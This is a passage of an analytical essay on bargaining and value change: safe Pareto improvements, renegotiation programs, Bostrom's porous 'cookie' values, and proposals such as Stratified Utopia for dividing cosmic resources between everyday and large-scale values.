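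The countries keep their original values, and only their representatives adopt new ones. Each representative wants the desert as much as before but also wants to avoid something harmless. So the representatives' values don't move toward each other or toward a different resource.

One party can sometimes make a safe Pareto improvement alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource that the second robot controls. The first robot has an incentive to steal, so the second restricts its access, which makes both less efficient. The first robot's owner can forbid it from stealing and adjust its goals so that the robots' choice between two possible projects has the same structure as before. The second robot then relaxes its controls, and both owners gain.

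### When are new goals necessary?

Parties that can make binding agreements may still be unable to agree on a particular outcome. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with Chicken, a game in which two players each dare or swerve, and both suffer badly if both dare. If each expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to toss a coin for who gets to dare. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this dispute because it benefits both players whichever of them is right.

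Sauerberg and Oesterheld achieve such improvements without changing anyone's goals. In what they call a token game, the players write their choices on paper, reveal them, and then do what they had agreed to do in response. In their version of Chicken, each player gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, but would never do so on its own, because conceding gives it 0 and the first player 8.

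The players can use these outcomes, along with payments to each other, to create a token game in which every payoff is halfway between its original value and 5. The payoff of −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays the same. For example, if the first player dares in the token game and the second swerves, the second concedes in reality and receives 3 from the first, which leaves the first with 5 and the second with 3. The token game has the same structure as the original, so the players should make the same choices and cannot end up worse off.

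This method does not work for Aliceland and Bobbesia. A token game must keep the relative sizes of each player's payoffs, and the original game already has several outcomes that cannot be improved for one country without harming the other. The payoffs in those outcomes must stay the same, so the −3 cannot be raised alone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that two different outcomes of this kind rule out any such improvement between two players, even if the players can also destroy some of their own utility. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this limit because the payoffs still follow the old pattern when measured by the representatives' new goals.

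Players have another option if they can sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result of the token game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that such contracts make some improvement possible in essentially every game except those where the players' utilities always have the same sum. A and B's game is one of these exceptions when they have identical valuations and divide everything without fighting, because their utilities then always add up to 1.

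### Would each party choose to take part?

The two sides may disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) examine when each party would choose to take part, given its beliefs about the other. In their model, the parties act through computer programs that can read each other's code. A renegotiation program begins with a default plan. If the two default plans would lead to a wasteful outcome and both programs specify the same improvement, they switch to it. Otherwise, each follows its default plan.

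DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two AI assistants that have to choose one of three times for a meeting. The first time is worth 3 to one assistant's principal and 1 to the other's, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different times, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its principal's favourite time because it expects the other to give way. Renegotiation programs could switch to the third time whenever both insist.

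DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each party expects to do at least as well with a renegotiation program as without one, if the party is certain that others will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If renegotiation fails, the party still has its default plan, and if it succeeds, the result is an improvement. But both programs still have to specify the same improvement.

To deal with this, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. They prove that each party can then be sure of at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 each instead of nothing.

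The proof requires the parties to know each other's payoffs and their programs to read each other's code accurately. The shared rule must not make anyone worse off when both sides accept additional outcomes that are at least as good for everyone. A party that expects to do equally well with a larger or smaller set of acceptable outcomes must choose the larger one. Each party must also be certain that accepting more outcomes will not lead the other to offer less.

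That last assumption is doubtful. B might include A's favourite outcome in its set only because it fears getting nothing. If A's program always adds an acceptable fallback, B could remove A's favourite and rely on the fallback. A could add the fallback only when B's program does not do this, but that might not repair the proof.

The guarantee is also very weak if the parties can divide resources in any proportion. Giving everything to B is efficient, so the lowest payoff A can get in an efficient division is 0, and the same is true for B. The theorem therefore rules out a war that would leave both worse off than losing everything, but not the fight that destroys 30 percent, from which each party can expect 0.35. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that their assumptions do not support a stronger guarantee.

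Programs could still negotiate a better result than the guaranteed minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention two parties that hold a lottery for a territory instead of going to war over it, with each side's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war. A and B are equally strong, so each would have a 50 percent chance, and the lottery would raise the expected payoff from 0.35 to 0.5. If they could enforce the lottery's result, A would do better than by moving to the far region, and neither would have to change what it wants.

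### Porous values

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), Nick Bostrom proposes giving an AI an additional value that others can satisfy using very few resources. The AI would want a "cookie" to exist in every Hubble volume, a region about the size of the observable universe. The cookie might be a small data file that has no other use. The AI cannot put cookies in distant volumes itself, so it would have to trade with the AIs that other civilisations have built there. Bostrom calls such a value porous because it covers an enormous space but leaves almost all of it free for other purposes.

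These AIs could not communicate, so Bostrom relies on acausal trade, in which each side does its part because it predicts that the other will do the same. Alien AIs would make cookies, and in return the AI would give them some influence over how it uses its own resources.

Suppose the AI's main goal gives it a positive utility of U₁, and U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that make a cookie. Leaving out a tiny correction, Bostrom sets the AI's total utility at

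U₁(1 + γU₂),

where γ determines how much cookies matter. Suppose its designers made a mistake, so that its main goal is to make paperclips, and it controls 100 billion galaxies. If γ is 0.1, a rise of one percentage point in U₂ increases its utility by about 0.1 percent. It would therefore give up as many as 100 million galaxies in exchange. Bostrom gives a figure of one billion, which is ten times what his formula implies.

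Bostrom assumes that the aliens capture 1 percent of the value of this trade, that 1 percent of them care at all about humans, and that human-friendly values have 1 percent of the influence among those who do. Humanity would then receive about 100 galaxies by the corrected figure, not the 1,000 he estimates.

The porous value is a loss by the AI's main goal alone, because the AI gives up galaxies in exchange for cookies, which make no paperclips. The designers may still gain by their own values, because the porous value works like insurance. They lose some resources if they gave the AI the right main goal, but it can save something for humanity if they gave it the wrong one. Bostrom also suggests that sharing influence might be nice for its own sake, and that other civilisations might do the same.

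Porous values move the AI away from what others want, since nobody else has any use for the cookie. They are closer to a shift toward uncontested resources than surrogate goals are, because the AI gives up contested resources to satisfy its new value. But the alien AIs decide how it uses those resources, so it acts more in line with their values.

A badly designed porous value could cause a lot of waste. If the AI counted how many other AIs made cookies, some of them might copy themselves to gain more influence. Counting only AIs that arose independently would discourage this, but it could give an AI a reason to prevent others from arising. If too many AIs made cookies, the baking could use up everything they gained from the trade, so Bostrom suggests counting only a limited number of the nearest ones. The AI might also refuse to give anything in return if it expected others to make the same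 cookies anyway. To address this, Bostrom suggests that it value only cookies that others make specifically to trade with it.

### Changing values to earn trust

An agent might also change its values so that others can trust it. Omohundro allowed that an agent could benefit from adopting a desire for retribution if this deterred attackers, and other AI researchers have applied the same reasoning to promises. Suppose an AI would benefit from Alice's help but would have no reason to reward her afterwards. Alice would expect this and refuse to help. If the AI came to hate breaking its word, and she could see this, she would help and the AI would do better by its original values. This works only if the AI's success depends on how others treat it and they can observe at least part of its new values.

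The same argument can support adopting someone else's goals. An AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks might each come to value both equally. They would then have no reason to fight, and if this lets them trust each other and work together, each can expect more of what it originally wanted.

In the example where the first to attack has an 80 percent chance of winning, suppose A and B each give a weight of t to the other's utility and 1 − t to their own, both measured by their original values. An equal split is still worth 0.5 to each, but an attack is now worth 0.56 − 0.42t to the attacker. If t is greater than one-seventh, neither wants to attack and both keep 0.5. A does better than the 0.4 it would get by moving to the far region, but B does worse than the 0.6 it would get in that case.

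This works only if both parties change. If only A came to care about B, B would still prefer attacking to an equal split. A's move to the less contested far region prevents the fight without any change by B. A could also prevent it alone by giving B 60 percent of both regions and caring enough about B not to want that share back, which requires a t of at least 0.26. A would again have 0.4 by its original values.

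Repeated changes of values could reverse an agent's original goal. Suppose the two AIs, which now both value paperclips and thumbtacks, meet a stronger one that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its values. They might agree because they expect the alliance to make enough thumbtacks to outweigh, by their current values, the loss of every paperclip. The AI that once wanted only paperclips would then be helping to eliminate them.

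The AI could have protected itself by making its first change only on condition that it never accept a later one that was worse by its original values. But its partner would then have had less reason to trust it, because the AI might later stop caring about thumbtacks if that would produce more paperclips.

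## Which cosmic resources could be uncontested, and for which values?

A party that changes its values to avoid a conflict needs something else to want, preferably something its rivals can easily spare. Space contains a great deal that might qualify. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that anyone starting from Earth could ever reach less than 5 percent of the galaxies we can observe. The expansion of space is accelerating, so even light leaving Earth can never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light-years away.

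By a common estimate, that still leaves about 20 billion galaxies, with at least 10²¹ stars in total. *A Map of the Universe* gives about 2 × 10²¹ stars. Both calculations assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, stays constant. But Quanta Magazine's *Is Dark Energy Getting Weaker?* (2025) describes signs that it may have weakened over the last few billion years. If the acceleration eventually stopped, the limit might disappear.

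### What one galaxy is worth

Suppose the goal of a value system is to have as many happy lives as possible, and every galaxy can support the same number. Giving up one galaxy then reduces the achievable total by one twenty-billionth. Giving up the whole Local Group, the 55 gravitationally bound galaxies that include our own, reduces it by less than three billionths.

If light leaves Earth a year later, the farthest distance it can reach shrinks by one light-year. The sphere it can reach has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years and contains 20 billion galaxies, so shrinking the radius by one light-year removes about 3.6 of them. A value system that could already expand at almost the speed of light would therefore lose as much from negotiating for 100 days as from giving up a galaxy, and as much from negotiating for 15 years as from giving up the Local Group.

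A single distant galaxy is therefore practically uncontested, even if some party wants every galaxy. But if 10 billion people each took one, half of the total would be gone.

### Place, time and kind of resource

Many people care about particular places. Someone devoted to Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges has no use for a replica in another galaxy, while someone who wants as much happiness as possible may not mind where it occurs. These two can easily divide space between them. But attachment to a place makes conflict worse when two groups care about the same one. Some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built on the Temple Mount, and others would mourn if its builders destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque.

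People also differ in when they want resources. Those who mainly want to help people alive today need resources soon, while others don't care when they get theirs. Patient people could let the impatient go first, but this works only for resources that survive being used. If the impatient burn a star's fuel in the first million years, none is left for later. Patient people also tend to save more, so they may gradually come to own what the impatient want.

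*Convergence and Compromise*, an essay by Forethought, adds that groups may also want different kinds of resources. Some might want rocky planets warm enough to live on, and others might want to preserve especially beautiful parts of space. These differences may shrink as technology improves, because a planet that one group wants to live on is also raw material for another group's computers.

Finally, parties may differ in how much risk they accept. Even an advanced civilisation might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A cautious party would prefer resources it is sure of, which leaves the uncertain ones to a bolder party. The two parties may compete again if a probe finds the galaxy empty.

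### Wanting enough and wanting more

A value system that needs only a modest amount of resources leaves almost everything to others, wherever its share is located. Suppose A's utility rises in proportion to its share until it has 1 percent of the cosmos and then stops, while B's keeps rising. The Nash-welfare division gives A exactly that 1 percent. If A had less, giving it slightly more would raise its utility by a larger proportion than it would reduce B's. At 1 percent, A has its maximum utility of 1 and B has 0.99.

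If A's wants had kept growing like B's, each would have had a utility of 0.5. A could almost double B's utility by learning to be satisfied with 1 percent, but by A's original values, its utility would fall from 0.5 to 0.01. Since A would have found no new interest, this change resembles becoming content with nothing.

People who now seem easy to satisfy may not stay that way. Forethought points out that selfish people can also want ever more galaxies. Someone might want to collect galaxies for their own sake, build ever more shrines to themselves, or own larger works of art than a rival. The desire to outdo a rival has no natural limit, because the rival can always build something bigger.

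The timing of an agreement therefore matters. People bargaining today might settle for things they soon have enough of, such as a comfortable life. Once rich, they would already have those things, and their remaining wants might be as limitless as anyone else's.

### Stratified Utopia

*Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 essay, uses several of these differences to plan a division of the cosmos between "mundane" values, such as raising children and being admired by friends, and "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values tend to gain little from resources beyond a human scale, and to favour the near future and physical surroundings. Exotic values tend to keep gaining from each additional galaxy, treat all times alike and accept simulated worlds. The plan therefore gives mundane values the resources near Earth, and exotic values the distant galaxies and the far future.

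The plan has ten layers centred on Earth. People in the innermost layer lead ordinary lives without extreme poverty or factory farming. People further out live for centuries, have mechanical bodies or inhabit simulations. The outermost layers may contain no recognisable people, only matter arranged to produce as much as possible of whatever idealised values favour.

*Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) made a similar proposal earlier, which was to preserve Earth and its surroundings for existing life and use the rest of the cosmos to produce as much moral value as possible. It mentions a still older suggestion, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, to keep the Milky Way for people and turn almost everything else into pleasure.

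*Stratified Utopia* gives a numerical example in which all nearby resources are worth 100 and all distant ones are worth 1 under everyday values, and the reverse is true under large-scale values. An equal split gives each side 50.5 out of a possible 101. If each side takes what it prefers, both get 100. When each side's valuations are scaled to total 1, they are about (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), and each side gets about 0.99. The joint surplus is about 0.98, almost the maximum for two parties.

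The claim that each side could get about 99 percent of what it wants therefore depends on the weights in the example. Those weights are plausible for someone who would feel no loss on learning that the universe was a tenth of the size they had thought. The author reports feeling this way about weekend parties, but admits that people may feel differently about a concrete offer of distant resources than about an abstract universe.

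The argument that such a division will actually happen has four premises:

| Premise | Author's probability | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Resources go to whoever values them most | 75% | Humanity dies out first, or the outcome is terrible for every value |
| Everyday and large-scale values have similar influence | 50% | One value system, a misaligned AI or an alien civilisation dominates |
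| They still want different resources when the division takes place | 45% | Everyday values come to want distant galaxies |
| The division lasts | 30% | Someone breaks the agreement or wins a war |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 percent, which the author calls a naive calculation. It is valid only if each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true. In reply to a reader, the author later suggested 5 to 10 percent and said that further thought could easily change the estimate.

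The case for the top premise is that very different processes could lead to the same division. In a market, people with everyday values would trade distant galaxies for guarantees about Earth. In a war, each side would use most of its strength to defend what it wanted most. An all-powerful ruler who had both kinds of values would use each resource for the purpose it suited best. The argument about war is the weakest, because a side that wins outright need not leave the loser anything. One reader of the essay expected this outcome.

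Aliens seem less of a threat to the plan than the essay suggests. It cites an estimate that humanity might control only 100,000 to 30 million galaxies before meeting another civilisation, and raises the concern that this might be too little for everyday values. But those values supposedly level off at a human scale, and even 100,000 galaxies would be far more than enough to satisfy them.

The expansion of space has mixed effects on whether the division would last. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) considers a civilisation that spreads from one galaxy at almost the speed of light. Settlers who go beyond half the maximum distance arrive too late to send any message home, because the expansion of space will keep it from getting there. The region beyond that distance makes up seven-eighths of the volume the civilisation finally fills.

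Earth could therefore never learn whether these settlers had kept a bargain, but neither they nor their descendants could ever return to conquer Earth. Nearer neighbours remain a danger for much longer. Ord estimates that the Local Group will lose contact with other groups in about 150 billion years.

*Stratified Utopia* considers only differences in values that people already have. Nobody in it comes to want distant galaxies in order to leave Earth to others. It shows how much a difference in values could be worth, but doesn't address whether anyone should create one.

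### Values that reach into other regions

Dividing space does not satisfy a party that cares about what others do with their shares. One reader of *Stratified Utopia* imagined a person who sees wild nature as full of terrible suffering and another for whom life in an AI-managed environment would be torture. Neither can accept the other's ideal world, even if it is far away.

The author replied that the plan relies on the values people actually have. People who worry most about suffering in nature usually care about its total amount, so distant galaxies matter far more to them than Earth does. Someone who cared only about whether any suffering existed on Earth would be a real problem for the plan, but the author thinks such people are rare.

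This answer works better for Earth than for the rest of the plan. Someone who cares about total suffering will care about what happens in every distant galaxy, including those that others own. If agents with other values ran simulations full of misery there, the two sides would be in conflict over most of the cosmos. Changing A's values so that A moved to a remote galaxy would not help B if B objected to what A did there.

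Some people might also want the stars left alone. Baum and Owe discuss the view that natural processes have value even where nothing lives, which would make every untouched galaxy contested. They doubt that this value outweighs the value of what people could create in place of those processes, but they accept the argument as logically sound.

### Descendants and unfair deals

Children do not always share their parents' values. If the people of Earth sold their claims to distant galaxies, their descendants might come to want those galaxies and feel trapped by the deal. They could still send ships, but other people would already be there.

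Keeping some galaxies in reserve would provide insurance at little sacrifice. Setting aside 1 percent would leave 200 million galaxies for anyone who later changed their mind, while those who want every galaxy would give up only 1 percent of their total. Free movement between the regions could also help, as long as migrants followed the rules of the region they entered.

*Stratified Utopia* suggests blocking the flow of information from the outer layers to the inner ones, partly so that ordinary life keeps its meaning. This would also make everyday values less likely to change. However, it would keep later generations from learning what their ancestors had traded away, which makes the deal harder to defend.

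Even the original sale might be unfair. Critics compare such deals to taking advantage of villagers who do not know a drought is coming by buying their rivers and reservoirs. Defenders respond by imagining two alien species, one that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants only to protect a single sacred teacup. If the paperclip makers take the cosmos but leave the other species a safe region around its home, it is hard to see how they have exploited anyone.

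Which comparison fits depends on why people are willing to sell. The villagers would change their minds if they knew more, but the teacup protectors would not. *Stratified Utopia* gives only a 45 percent chance that everyday and large-scale values will still want different resources when the division takes place. If that is right, many people who sold their claims today might regret it, like the villagers. The paper also calls it troubling that one side would get 99 percent of the stars, but suggests that counting stars may be as poor a way to judge a bargain as counting gold or land.

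### Can an impartial view choose a place?

Many moral views hold that location does not matter in itself. Suppose A wants happiness and B wants wisdom, wherever they occur. A then comes to care only about happiness in the western half of the cosmos, and B only about wisdom in the eastern half.

Each can then fully satisfy its adopted values, but neither gains by its original values, because there is no more happiness or wisdom than before. A has also lost part of its moral view, because it would no longer see any reason to prevent terrible misery in the east, even if it could do so while giving up almost nothing. If A only wanted to stay out of B's way, it could keep its values and promise to remain in the west.

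Restricting concern to one period of time has the same effect. Someone who counts all happiness equally can let others go first if they lose little by waiting, but they cannot stop caring about people who live early without adopting a different view.

Someone with impartial values can still prefer one place to another because of what is there. Baum and Owe think Earth is especially worth preserving because it is full of life. They also warn against ethical geocentrism, the bias of favouring values merely because they come from Earth. Someone with impartial values would value the same life just as highly on another planet, so they cannot rank regions by what suits their rivals.

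A may have more freedom over questions it has not settled. Forethought points out that even two people who agreed to maximise happiness would have to decide which experiences are best and which kinds of minds produce them most efficiently. If these questions have no correct answers, A could choose answers that conflict less with B's aims. If they do have correct answers, choosing for the sake of cooperation could lead A to produce the wrong thing across billions of galaxies.

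People can choose a place more freely for personal and communal projects, such as founding a city, tending a garden or building a monument, because they need not believe that their site matters more than any other. They could come to love an unclaimed galaxy much as settlers come to love a new valley. This is easier before they become attached to somewhere else, since a community that already reveres one river cannot simply decide to revere another.

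Changes of this kind help others most when they free up space in a crowded place. Suppose ten communities share a valley on Earth, and one comes to want a valley in a distant galaxy instead. The other nine can divide its share of the old valley, while an agent that wants every galaxy loses only a twenty-billionth of its total. Strictly speaking, that loss means the change is not a cooperative shift, but the loss is negligible next to what the other communities gain.

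If two value systems both place value on every galaxy, one would have to stop valuing a large part of the cosmos to make much difference to the other. Baum and Owe suggest dividing space outside Earth's surroundings into slices, like a pie, with each governed by a different moral view. This might prevent a war, but it wouldn't create a surplus for views that value only quantity, because they would all value each slice by its size.

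### When moral views can trade

Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about trade between groups with different moral views who keep their original values. In its example, most people want a better version of ordinary life and would be satisfied with the Milky Way, while a small group of utilitarians wants everything else. Both groups could get nearly all they want, even if the utilitarians began with much less power, because the majority hardly values the galaxies it gives up.

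AI systems much more capable than people could make such deals easier to find and negotiate, and perhaps make contracts impossible to break. But some reasons for trade might disappear. Investors now trade partly because their expectations differ, and better advice could bring those expectations closer together.

People who always want more galaxies, and who care no less about the distant future than the near future, have much less to offer each other. Sometimes they can use the same resources to satisfy both sets of values. For example, someone who wants bliss and someone who wants wisdom might create beings that are both blissful and wise. But Forethought expects such hybrids to work poorly if each set of values is best satisfied by a very specific arrangement of matter.

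People's views can be too similar for them to trade. Suppose Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob would want the same resources for worship, and no ceremony could honour both gods. Either of them could probably gain more from a deal with Claudia.

If trade adds little, the resources each view starts with matter much more. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with limitless wants as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist of this kind, altruists would make up about 1 percent of the people competing for the distant galaxies. They would also have to agree with each other, which is far from certain.

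Threats may be a larger obstacle than a lack of possible trades. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she could threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her resources. Bob would be worse off whether he gave in or she carried out the threat. Even if people used only 1 percent of all resources to carry out threats, the result could be disastrous on views that consider some harms very bad. If a galaxy of the worst things is 100 times as bad as a galaxy of the best things is good, that 1 percent would outweigh the good in the other 99 percent.

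Forethought also sees a danger in concentrated power, because a view held by no one in power has no one to trade on its behalf. Majority rule creates a different problem if the majority bans something it has no use for but a minority values highly. Irreversible early decisions could rule out the best trades before anyone has thought of them.

### Making different things

Parties can also specialise in what they produce without changing what they want. Some writers on acausal trade, in which agents cooperate by predicting each other, apply this idea to separate universes. The laws of physics might differ between universes, so something that is hard to create in one could be easy to create in another. Agents in each universe could produce what is easiest to make there, partly for people elsewhere who want it.

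Suppose A wants widgets and B wants diamonds, and each controls one universe. A's universe can produce 1 widget or 10 diamonds, and B's can produce 10 widgets or 1 diamond. If each makes only what it wants, A gets 1 widget and B gets 1 diamond. If each makes what the other wants, A gets 10 widgets and B gets 10 diamonds. Each then has ten times as much of what it wants, and neither has changed its values.

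Now suppose A comes to want diamonds because its universe is so good at making them. A can make 10 for itself and no longer has a reason to cooperate with B, who can offer only widgets. If they had been cooperating, the trade ends and B drops from 10 diamonds to 1. A still has 10 of what it wants, but by its original values it has lost 10 widgets.

This kind of cooperation requires A to care about widgets that it can never see or use. Someone who wants a garden to walk in gains nothing from one in another universe. Impartial views are better suited to this cooperation because they value happiness or wisdom wherever it exists. Their impartiality lets them specialise in production, but it also makes it hard for them to specialise in what they want.
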